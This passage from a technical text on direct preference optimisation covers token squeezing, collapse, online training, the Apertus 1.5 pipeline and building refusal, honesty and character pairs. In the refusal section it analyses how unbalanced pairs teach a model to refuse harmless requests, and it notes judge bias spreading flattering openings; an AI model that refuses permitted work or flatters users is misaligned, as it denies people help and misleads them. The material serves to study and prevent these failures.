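With λ = 5, the policy at −45 and −60 has a penalty of 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5. This reduces the margin from 1.7 to −0.8 and gives a loss of 1.17, higher than at the start. A policy at −40 and −55 has the same margin but no penalty, so its loss is 0.168. The DPO-Positive penalty stops pushing up the chosen response's probability once it is back at its reference value. It therefore encourages less imitation than an SFT term does, which makes it the more natural choice when the chosen responses are of middling quality.

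### Squeezing probability into the likeliest tokens

Ren and Sutherland describe a second mechanism, the squeezing effect, for falls that similar pairs do not explain. It occurs when training lowers the probability of text that the model was already unlikely to write.

Suppose a gradient step lowers the log-probability of one token. If the policy can adjust every token's score separately, a step of size 1 changes the scores as follows, where p is the token's current probability:

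- The lowered token's score falls by 1 − p.
- Every other token's score rises by its own p.

The most likely token therefore gets the largest increase in score. Converting the scores back into probabilities can leave tokens with small increases less likely than before. The table shows the effect of one step on four tokens, first when the step lowers the very unlikely token S, then when it lowers the fairly likely token Q.

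| Token | Before | After lowering S | After lowering Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| R | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

Lowering S frees only 0.008 of probability, yet P gains 0.10, nearly all of it from Q and R. If Q were the start of a good answer, the model would be less likely to write it. Lowering Q instead moves more probability, but most of P's gain comes from Q. Rejected responses written by other models are often unlikely under the policy, so lowering them is more likely to cause squeezing than lowering responses sampled from the policy.

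The table covers only the downward half of a DPO step. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the side effects of the two halves cancel, and the chosen token becomes more likely. But two real responses soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes apply after different texts and affect each other only through shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this setting.

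Their experiments still showed the predicted pattern. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases that were not in the data. All of these fell during DPO. Only the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response rose. Summed over positions, it went from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a faster rise than SFT had produced for the chosen responses. Most DPO runs use far fewer passes, so the effect should be weaker in a normal run.

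A developer can log the same quantity by recording the probability of the top token along a few fixed responses. If that probability rises while every tracked response becomes less likely, probability is concentrating on tokens that were already likely. Ren and Sutherland expect repeated phrases in the outputs when this happens.

Their remedy was to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, with ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers won 47 per cent of comparisons with those of a normally prepared model. After four passes of DPO on both models, they won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude. The approach makes sense if the rejected responses are decent answers, as many are, but it would be risky if they contained harmful content or errors that DPO might not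 fully remove.

Later papers propose changing the training step instead. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of rejected responses is useful until they become extremely unlikely, and weakens this effect only from that point. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses a training method that favours regions where the loss is flatter.

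### The downward push over a whole run

An analysis of one update may not describe thousands of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, therefore examined the upward and downward halves of the DPO loss separately across entire runs. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and went back to earlier checkpoints. At each one they computed

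δ = ∇L_end · ∇L_half

where L_end is the SFT loss on those final answers and L_half is one half of the DPO loss. A positive δ means that a small step on that half makes the final answers more likely. The score for a full update predicted the actual one-step change almost perfectly.

In a task where models had to forget certain answers, the loss had only a downward half, and δ stayed positive throughout. This fits the squeezing account, in which lowering the probability of some text steers the model towards particular alternatives. In DPO, by contrast, the upward half drove the model towards its final answers, and the downward half had no clear effect on where it ended up. Wang and colleagues found this by training Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback and testing it on held-out prompts from the same dataset.

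On prompts from HH-RLHF, a different dataset, the upward half at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the downward half moved it away, much as a regulariser would. Later in training, the two swapped roles. The downward half had a similar influence late in the training of Qwen3 1.7B.

These results limit how much the squeezing account can explain, since the part of the loss that pushes down rejected responses does not consistently determine which answers the model ends up writing. The results do not show whether those final answers are good, because they were not chosen for quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the late effect may help DPO generalise to new kinds of prompt. If so, weakening the downward push for the whole run could remove that benefit along with the harm. They report better results from varying the strength of the push by stage.

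### Collapse onto a single token

In the most extreme failure, a model repeats one token whatever the prompt. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B to rank four responses to each of 5,383 driving prompts. Their loss scores each response by its average log-probability per token, as SimPO does, and has no reference model. After 504 steps, the model ranked the best of four held-out responses first 99.5 per cent of the time, but it answered almost every prompt by repeating "textt", a token the original model ranked far down its vocabulary. Of 17 pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed onto one token or the forms of one word within six times as much training.

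Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a nearly identical vector that training had added to the hidden state at every position, for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7. A loss based on this difference therefore hardly changes. The output layer, however, turns the shift into a constant bonus for certain tokens, and one of them becomes the model's top choice when its bonus exceeds the margin by which the original model favoured its own first choice.

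Two experiments support this cause directly. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model made it collapse on every held-out prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the resulting bonuses from the collapsed model's scores cut the share of degenerate answers on 60 prompts from 100 per cent to zero.

Ordinary DPO did not collapse. The runs in the table started from pretrained Llama 2 7B and used UltraFeedback pairs. "Long" runs had three times the standard amount of training. A reward model compared each run's answers with those of the starting model.

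| Loss | Run | Stopping gap per token | Degenerate answers (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | Standard | 42 | 99 | 25 |
| Per-token ranking with a reference | Long | 42 | 99 | 17 |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Standard | 2.4 | 0.7 | 10 |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | Long | 2.4 | 80 | 7 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Standard | 0.3 | 3 | 68 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | Long | 0.3 | 1 | 66 |

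The stopping gap is the difference in log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses at which the loss almost stops pushing them apart. Li and colleagues set it at a scaled margin of 5, where a pair's weight is about 1 per cent of its starting value. The per-token ranking loss has a stopping gap of 5/0.12, or 42. DPO sums log-probabilities over the response, so for responses of 182 tokens its gap is 5/(0.1 × 182), or 0.3. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent collapse, so the reference model is not what protects DPO.

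The protection therefore depends on β. At β = 0.01, which gave some of the best results in other studies, the same formula gives DPO a stopping gap of 2.7, slightly above SimPO's. Such runs won't necessarily collapse, because most start from an SFT model and stop after one pass, but the safe result at β = 0.1 may not hold for long runs at 0.01.

Starting from an SFT model made SimPO more stable, but long training could still make the model worse. With the official SimPO settings and a Llama 3 8B SFT model, no single token came to dominate the output. The reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the SFT model's on 63 per cent of prompts after the standard run, but on only 34 per cent after the long one. Counting repeated phrases would not have detected this decline, as none of the long run's samples was degenerate. A better sign was the new answers' falling likelihood under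 the SFT model, as their average negative log-probability per token rose from 1.35 to 3.86.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies on long runs with the driving data. One rare token still received 71 per cent of the probability that training had displaced when they added an SFT term, and 81 per cent when they used DPO-Positive. Their own method keeps the shared shift out of the loss and penalises its effect on token scores, which reduced that share to 20 per cent. The SFT term still looks adequate in practice. Only 2 per cent of samples from the model trained with it were degenerate, compared with 24 per cent for DPO-Positive and 6 to 12 per cent for the new method. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 64 per cent with the SFT term and 65 per cent with the new method.

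The shared shift can also serve as a warning. It is calculated by averaging the difference in hidden states between a checkpoint and the starting model, and the output layer shows which tokens it favours. In seven of nine models, the token that later dominated the output was already among the eight most favoured, up to 1,200 steps in advance. Li and colleagues found this in completed runs and have not yet used it to stop one. They also ran most settings only once.

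### Over-optimisation and when to stop

Collapse is rare in ordinary DPO, but a slower decline is common. In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. DPO's margin can also keep rising after quality starts to fall. Rafailov and others reported in 2024 that models trained with DPO and related losses deteriorate in this way at many levels of KL divergence, often before the end of the first pass over the data. The win rate of Park and colleagues' dialogue model also peaked early in the first pass.

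Accuracy on held-out preference pairs gives little warning that a model is getting worse. In Li and colleagues' runs, it levelled off at 93 to 97 per cent within 300 to 500 steps, while the margin kept growing. Across 17 UltraFeedback runs, models with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower win rates, with a rank correlation of −0.78 when one reward model judged the answers and −0.79 when another did. The runs used several losses, including some that collapsed, so the correlation would probably be weaker among ordinary DPO runs. It is still a good reason not to choose a checkpoint by held-out accuracy.

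If the margin keeps growing after accuracy has levelled off, the developer should compare answers from several checkpoints and keep the best one. Training for longer with an SFT term is worth trying only if that checkpoint is not good enough. Early stopping requires only the evaluations, but it cannot repair a dataset in which most pairs consist of two similar refusals. In that experiment the damage occurred within only 12 updates, so the developer has to change the pairs before training starts.

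## Drawing new responses from the model as it trains

A fixed preference dataset contains the mistakes of the models that generated its responses, but the policy's mistakes change during training. Suppose the SFT model wrongly gives trapped air as the reason ice floats in 30 per cent of its answers on the subject, and includes a made-up statistic in 2 per cent. If it generates two answers to each prompt, exactly one of them will contain the trapped-air mistake in 42 per cent of pairs, and exactly one will contain a made-up statistic in 4 per cent. After some training, the policy makes the trapped-air mistake in 1 per cent of answers but includes a made-up statistic in 20 per cent. In new pairs, those figures would be 2 per cent for trapped air and 32 per cent for made-up statistics. The old dataset still has the original proportions, so most of its training signal concerns the trapped-air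 mistake, which the policy now rarely makes.

Training on a fixed dataset also cannot correct the model when it favours a response that nobody judged. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, one policy reached a low DPO loss by giving C a probability of 0.89. If new pairs were sampled from that policy, about a fifth of them would compare C with A or B, and a judge could then reject C if it was worse.

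### Iterative, online and semi-online DPO

Iterative DPO refreshes the data in rounds:

1. The current model writes several responses to every prompt in a set.
2. A labeller picks a chosen and a rejected response to each prompt.
3. The developer trains the model on all the pairs with DPO.
4. The trained model writes the responses for the next round.

Online DPO repeats the cycle for every batch. The policy generates responses to a few hundred prompts, an automatic labeller forms the pairs, and the trainer makes one update before the policy generates more responses. People are too slow to do the labelling. If a person needs five minutes to score four responses, scoring 12 responses to each of 256 prompts would take 64 hours of work per update.

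In semi-online DPO, a separate copy of the model generates the responses, and the trainer overwrites this copy with the current policy every s updates. The procedure is online when s = 1 and offline if the trainer never overwrites the copy.

| Procedure | What the model writes | Who labels | When the reference changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Responses to the whole prompt set, once per round | People, an AI judge, a reward model or a program | Never, or at the start of each round |
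| Online | Responses to one batch, before every update | An AI judge, a reward model or a program | Never, or at chosen intervals |
| Semi-online | Responses to s batches, from a copy up to s updates old | An AI judge, a reward model or a program | Never, or whenever the copy changes |

Replacing the reference model is a separate decision from drawing new responses. Replacing it very frequently weakens the limit that β puts on drift, as it does in TR-DPO.

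### The 2025 comparison with GRPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these schedules and GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

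In the mathematics task, a program checked the final answers to problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. Each training pair contained a random correct response and a random incorrect one. In the chat task, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and each pair contained the best and worst responses to a prompt. The starting model wrote all the responses for the offline runs, so the gap between offline and online DPO measures the effect of stale responses, not of responses from other models.

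In the table, GPT-4 Turbo judged the length-controlled AlpacaEval comparisons and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
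| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, all the methods with refreshed responses beat offline DPO and differed little from one another. Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat, online DPO led GRPO by 8 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 4 on Arena-Hard. The evidence for infrequent refreshing is weaker for chat. Refreshing every 10 updates gave an Arena-Hard score 7 points below online DPO, and refreshing every 100 was too unstable to use. With only 1,000 chat prompts, 100 updates are about three passes over the data.

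Some of the gain in chat performance may come from the reward model giving higher scores to longer answers, since answers grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect. They tested only one starting model.

Online training also had problems. With a fixed reference, the answers in online mathematics runs could become very short, and the reward on validation problems fell. Updating the reference reduced this risk. In all the mathematics runs with refreshed responses, the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, dropped sharply. This is a problem because a policy that always writes nearly the same response leaves the labeller little to compare. Adding an entropy term to the loss did not reliably solve it.

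Some runs diverged suddenly. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are close to zero, made training more stable. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses did not help, because those responses had not become much less likely without it. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of using a single pair per prompt, made no substantial difference.

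Gains on one task did not carry over to the other. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. The model trained on both tasks scored 57.3 on Math500 and had an AlpacaEval win rate of 65.6, with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 62.8 for the model trained on chat alone.

### The coverage argument

Tajwar and others warned in 2024 that a fixed dataset can reinforce bad behaviour already present in the model that generated it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites that work among many experiments in which on-policy methods beat offline ones. It offers a theoretical explanation based on coverage, which is how well the responses sampled from a model reveal the differences that matter for the best policy.

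Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. The best policy would give each a probability of 0.5, but the starting model gives one of them only 0.01. Two samples from the starting model differ in 2 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for the best policy, and identical responses contain no information about preferences. The ratio of 50 to 2 per cent, about 25, is the coverage constant C, for which lower is better. If a first round of training raises the rare response's probability to 0.1, new samples differ in 18 per cent of cases and C falls to 2.8. The same number of pairs therefore provides much more information in the second round.

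For more than two responses, Kim and colleagues describe each response by a vector of features. V(π) is the covariance of those features when π writes the responses, and C is the smallest number for which

V(π*) ≤ C · V(π)

holds in every direction of the feature space, where π* is the best policy.

They then calculate that, leaving out constants, on-policy DPO needs C · ln(1/ε) pairs to bring the error in the policy's parameters down to ε, while in the worst case any method restricted to samples from the starting model needs C/ε². Here C is the worst value among policies within a distance R of the best one. At ε = 0.01, C is multiplied by 4.6 for on-policy DPO and by 10,000 for offline methods. Halving the error offline takes four times as much data, whereas each on-policy round reduces the error by a constant factor.

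The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels are drawn from those true preferences.
- The logarithm of each response's probability, relative to the starting model's, is a linear function of its features, up to a constant for each prompt.
- The best policy has this form, lies within the distance R of the starting model and keeps some variety in every feature direction.
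- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the best policy.
- Each round has enough pairs, and training fully minimises the DPO loss on them.

The number of pairs needed can be very large. It is proportional to C, which in general is at most e^(2R), or about 400 at R = 3 and 22,000 at R = 5. C may be much lower than this bound, but a model that almost never writes a good response still has little to learn from its own samples. The lower bound for offline learning also changes if another model wrote the data, because it then depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting model's. A fixed dataset from stronger models could cover good responses better than the policy's own early attempts.

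If a model solves a mathematics problem 2 per cent of the time, eight attempts include a correct one in only 15 per cent of cases. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the responses were all correct or all incorrect. Even when a pair is available, it may not be useful, as with the pairs of refusals that the models wrote themselves in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

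### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of fully open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers chose between offline and online DPO for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the final pipeline, DPO follows SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

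The prompts came from Olmo 3's Instruct preference dataset, without its responses or labels. For the offline data, 24 models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. Qwen3-235B scored the answers on four aspects, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. In the resulting 245,898 pairs, chosen responses averaged 4.90 out of 5 and rejected ones 1.13. Using many models did not remove every shortcut the trained model could learn, since one small model wrote 37.5 per cent of the rejected responses. Qwen3-235B wrote 21.6 per cent of the chosen ones, and the developers could not rule out that it favoured its own answers.

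They began with sweeps at 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Settings tried | Best setting | Gain over the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 60 | β = 0.05, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷, 512 pairs per update | 4.1 |
| Offline, length-normalised | 16, then higher values of β | β = 25, learning rate 10⁻⁶, 128 pairs | 5.5 |
| Intended as online | 3 learning rates | β = 0.1, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, 256 prompts | 4.4 |
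| Offline, then intended as online | 3 learning rates | The same | 5.4 |

The two offline sweeps started from the SFT version of Apertus 1.0. With the standard loss, the ten best settings were within 0.5 points of one another, and none had a β of 0.5 or more. Batch size made little difference. With length normalisation, the best gain fell to 4.4 when β was raised to 50, and to 3.2 at 100. The normalised loss was better on average but not for chat, where its best run scored 30.2 on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.7 for the best standard run.

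The other two sweeps started from an intermediate Apertus 1.5 checkpoint, on which length-normalised offline DPO gained 3.7 points. Because of a bug, the initial policy generated all the responses, so these runs were not really online. The developers later fixed the bug but kept the learning rate the sweep had selected, which may not be the best one for responses from the current policy.

From another 8B checkpoint, they compared ways of combining the two kinds of data. The mixture added 256 offline pairs to every online update.

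| Training | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

On the final SFT checkpoints, however, online DPO alone matched the mixture. The developers chose online DPO alone for the 8B model because it needed fewer data streams and stages.

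The 8B settings failed on the SFT version of Apertus 1.0 70B. Average answer length fell from 280 tokens to 160, the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3, and the mathematics score from 27.2 to 20.7. A learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a β of 0.25 or 0.35 avoided most of the damage. Another difficulty was that the 70B model that had gone through reinforcement learning already gave short answers.

| Training from the 70B reinforcement learning checkpoint | Average | Chat | Knowledge | Answer length (tokens) | Degenerate outputs (%) |
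|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 19.5 | 59.4 | 253 | 10.6 |
| Online | 55.5 | 24.2 | 61.7 | 231 | 2.2 |
| Mixture | 55.6 | 24.4 | 61.7 | 242 | 1.1 |
| Offline | 56.1 | 39.5 | 56.4 | 501 | 10.6 |

Offline DPO had the highest average score, largely because of its chat results, where AI judges may have rewarded longer answers. It lowered knowledge scores and did not reduce degenerate outputs, which online DPO made much rarer. The final 70B recipe first uses offline DPO to restore answer length, then applies online DPO.

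| Final setting | 8B online | 70B offline | 70B online |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 25, length-normalised | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch | 256 prompts | 128 pairs | 512 prompts |
| Responses sampled per prompt | 12 | – | 8 |
| Updates | 948 | 1,921 | 474 |
| Training nodes | 16 | 16 | 128 |
| Judging nodes | 8 | – | 16 |

Each stage makes one pass over the data, with a 10 per cent warm-up. In the online stages, a smaller judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scores only helpfulness, and the responses with the highest and lowest scores form the preference pair. The developers found that the four aspect scores were strongly correlated, and that this judge was at least as accurate as Qwen3-235B on three tests of judging.

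Preference training raised the average on the development benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 for the 8B model and from 55.3 to 61.2 for the 70B model. The gains on six held-out benchmarks were smaller, from 50.2 to 52.6 for the 8B model and from 55.7 to 56.4 for the 70B model. That may be partly because the held-out set contains no chat tests, where the 70B model improved most. But the 70B model's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 75.2 to 66.7, and HumanEval scores fell by about 3 points at both sizes.

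### When the policy judges itself

A self-rewarding language model writes several responses to a prompt, then scores them itself using a judging prompt with a rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair for DPO, and the trained model both writes and judges in the next round. If training also makes the model a better judge, its labels improve from round to round, unlike those of a frozen judge. Lanchantin and colleagues include 2024 work on this by Yuan and others among the iterative methods that did much better than offline DPO.

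The loop can amplify the judge's errors. Suppose the judge always prefers answers that begin by praising the question, and 10 per cent of the policy's answers do. With four responses per prompt, the chosen response begins with praise in 34 per cent of pairs and the rejected one in almost none. If training raises the policy's rate to 30 per cent, 76 per cent of the chosen responses in the next round will begin with praise. In a fixed dataset, the share would have stayed at 34 per cent. An outside judge with the same bias would have the same effect, but a self-judging model's standards can also shift as it trains. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate outputs.

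An Apertus experiment gives some evidence on the choice of judge, although it used a different training method. In the last stage of training the 8B model, a judge comments on a response, and the model learns to answer as it would have if it had seen the comment. The model's win rate on the principles it was learning to follow was 73.2 per cent when it commented on its own responses and 67.4 per cent when Qwen3.6-27B did. However, self-judging lowered performance on mathematics by roughly 3 per cent, so the developers used Qwen.

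Another safeguard is to add tasks whose answers a program can check, because the program checks them the same way throughout training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, adding these tasks prevented the loss in mathematics performance that chat training caused. A developer who still wants the policy to judge its own responses can test each round's model on the same human-labelled pairs, and stop if its agreement with people falls.

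### The cost of fresh responses

Online DPO can need fewer labels than a fixed dataset. For Apertus's offline data, Qwen3-235B scored 6.2 million responses on four aspects, which took about 25 million judge calls. The 8B online run sampled 2.9 million responses and made one call for each, using a judge that fits on one node instead of four.

The fixed dataset becomes cheaper per run when the developer reuses it. The 60 runs in the first sweep could all have used the same labelled pairs, whereas 60 full online runs would have needed about 175 million judge calls. Online training also occupies more hardware at once. The 8B run used 24 nodes, a third of them for judging, and the 70B run used 144, though each took under 12 hours. A developer can save money by settling the data format and prompt mix with offline runs, but should still tune the learning rate and β online, since the best offline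 values for Apertus were quite different from the best online ones.

Semi-online DPO reduces the time training spends waiting for responses, but not the number of responses needed. The copy of the model that generates them stays the same for s updates, so it can answer all the prompts for that interval in parallel while training continues. Based on the 2025 results, an interval of up to 100 updates is reasonable for mathematics, while 5 is a safer starting point for chat.

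## Training refusals, honesty and character with preference pairs

A developer can also use DPO to change a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, keeping to supported claims or speaking in a certain character. The loss stays the same, but the pairs need more care than pairs for general quality, because a refusal is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

### One pair of each kind

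These invented examples show three common kinds of pair.

| Purpose | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | "Write a text that will trick my grandmother into telling me her bank password." | A refusal, with advice on how she could give a relative formal access to her account | A message that pretends to come from her bank |
| Avoid a needless refusal | "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" | The command, and how to find the process number | A refusal to discuss killing |
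| Keep to supported claims | "Summarise this: the trial had 40 patients, and their blood pressure fell by 6 points on average." | Both figures, and a note that the text does not mention side effects | Both figures, and an invented claim that nobody had side effects |

The dataset has to balance harmful and harmless prompts because the policy can otherwise lower the loss by refusing everything. Suppose it has 900 harmful prompts, where the refusal is the chosen response, and 100 harmless ones, where the refusal is the rejected response. A policy that ignores the prompt could favour refusals by the same margin m everywhere. Its average loss is

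−0.9 log σ(m) − 0.1 log σ(−m)

which is lowest at m = 2.2, where it has fallen from 0.693 to 0.325. At β = 0.1, refusals of harmless requests are then over 3 billion times as likely, relative to the helpful answers, as they were under the reference model. With 500 prompts of each kind, favouring refusals everywhere cannot lower the loss at all.

Equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts are not enough if the two sets differ in some obvious way. If the harmful prompts mention weapons and the harmless ones ask for recipes, the policy can learn to refuse whenever a weapon comes up. Some harmless prompts should therefore use the same words as harmful ones, as the question about killing a process does. The developer should also leave out pairs in which both responses are refusals, because training on them made models refuse less in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

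Honesty pairs need a similar balance. If every chosen response admits ignorance, the policy may learn to deny knowing things it knows. Some pairs should therefore prefer a correct, direct answer to a needless "I don't know". The right choice depends on the model, and one way to make it is to sample ten answers to each question from the SFT model. The chosen response should be the direct answer if nearly all the samples are correct, and an admission of ignorance if they are mostly wrong and contradict one another.

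### Whose responses to use for safety

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of making safety pairs. They took six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and put each through SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then used each method to build pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, and trained each model on the pairs with DPO for three passes at β = 0.1.

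GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5, the most harmful. A reward model picked the best and worst responses mentioned in some rows.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
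| Human-preferred response from SafeRLHF | The model's own | 64 | 56 | 68 | 56.5 |
| From a larger open model | The model's own | 50 | 62 | 68 | 54.8 |
| From GPT-4o | The model's own | 56 | 52 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 26 | 17 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Human-preferred response from SafeRLHF | The other SafeRLHF response | 27 | 25 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 30 | 5 | 39 | 22.2 |
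| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16 | 3 | 29 | 14.3 |

Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for every model. The 40-point gap between these pairs and the GPT-4o pairs exaggerates the effect of the source, because the labelling differed too. In the GPT-4o pairs, the model's own response was always the rejected one, even if it was a good refusal. Comparing the model's own responses with the pool of 11 models is fairer, since a reward model labelled both sets. That gap is 8 points on average, and only 2 or 3 points for three of the six models. The results also leave out the SFT models' rates, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to improve them.

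Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to surface cues. With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. With the model's own responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Across all models and datasets, the safest results came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. When pairs were very hard to separate, the two responses may have differed too little in safety for the model to learn anything from them.

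However, they could not identify the cue. In the model they examined, the rate of harmful answers was 51 per cent for pairs of human-preferred and self-written responses. It was 49 per cent after they matched the responses' average lengths, 60 per cent after they removed formatting, and 53 per cent after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The surface-cue explanation is plausible, but wrongly rejected refusals could also account for part of the result.

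General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways for 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average score on five benchmarks varied by at most 2 points between datasets. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes changed more. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 47 on MMLU after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs and 37 after training on the GPT-4o pairs, but a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, offset most of that drop in the average.

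A sensible way to start building preference pairs for refusals is to sample several responses from the SFT model and have a reward model or AI judge pick the preferred and rejected ones. This only works if the model sometimes refuses. If it never refuses a certain kind of request, the developer has to get refusals from elsewhere or add some to the SFT data first.

### Training a character

A character is harder to specify than a refusal, because it should show in every answer. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, describe it in a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. One statement for a humorous assistant is about finding thoughtful ways to add levity to serious subjects. Constitutional AI used written principles to label comparisons, whereas this method uses them to write the chosen responses:

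1. The developer writes the constitution and several prompts that test each statement. Llama 3.3 70B expands these into a longer list, and the developer adds general prompts from LIMA, a small SFT dataset.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers the prompts with the constitution in its instructions. These answers are the chosen responses.
3. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. These answers are the rejected responses.
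4. The student trains on the pairs with DPO at β = 0.1, plus an SFT term on the chosen responses and a KL penalty.
5. The trained student writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on these with SFT.

The DPO data leaves out the teacher's instructions, so the student learns to show the character without a prompt. Maiya and colleagues trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 11 characters, including poetic, sarcastic, "loving", "flourishing" (candid and concerned with humanity's good) and deliberately harmful ones. The method also worked for the harmful character, so it can train bad values as well as good ones.

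In one of several tests of whether the character persisted, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise each of the 11 characters from a single answer. They then added instructions such as "Respond naturally only" to 500 prompts and checked whether the classifier still recognised the character. Models given the character only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The fully trained models kept their character best on average, ahead of those trained with DPO alone.

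In a second test, the original model answered a question in its usual style, the user asked for more, and the trained model had to continue. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

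DPO alone made the character show in most answers, but some of the models returned to their old style when the conversation already contained an ordinary answer. The SFT stage reduced this effect. It also added about 8 million tokens of training, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the reflective content.

GLM 4.5 Air also judged the fully trained models' answers more coherent than the DPO-only models' answers in 75 to 88 per cent of comparisons. This result may reflect preference leakage, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the chosen responses, although both sets of models had trained on them.

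Maiya and colleagues report no loss of general ability except with the harmful character, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing character and to 47.4 with the loving one. These drops are far larger than the standard errors of 1.2 points. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the flourishing character, while Gemma's barely changed. The test measures the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so the models may not have made more false statements in conversation. Still, a constitution that asks for candour did not make these models more accurate, and a developer who wants honesty should train and test for it separately.

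### What changes inside the model

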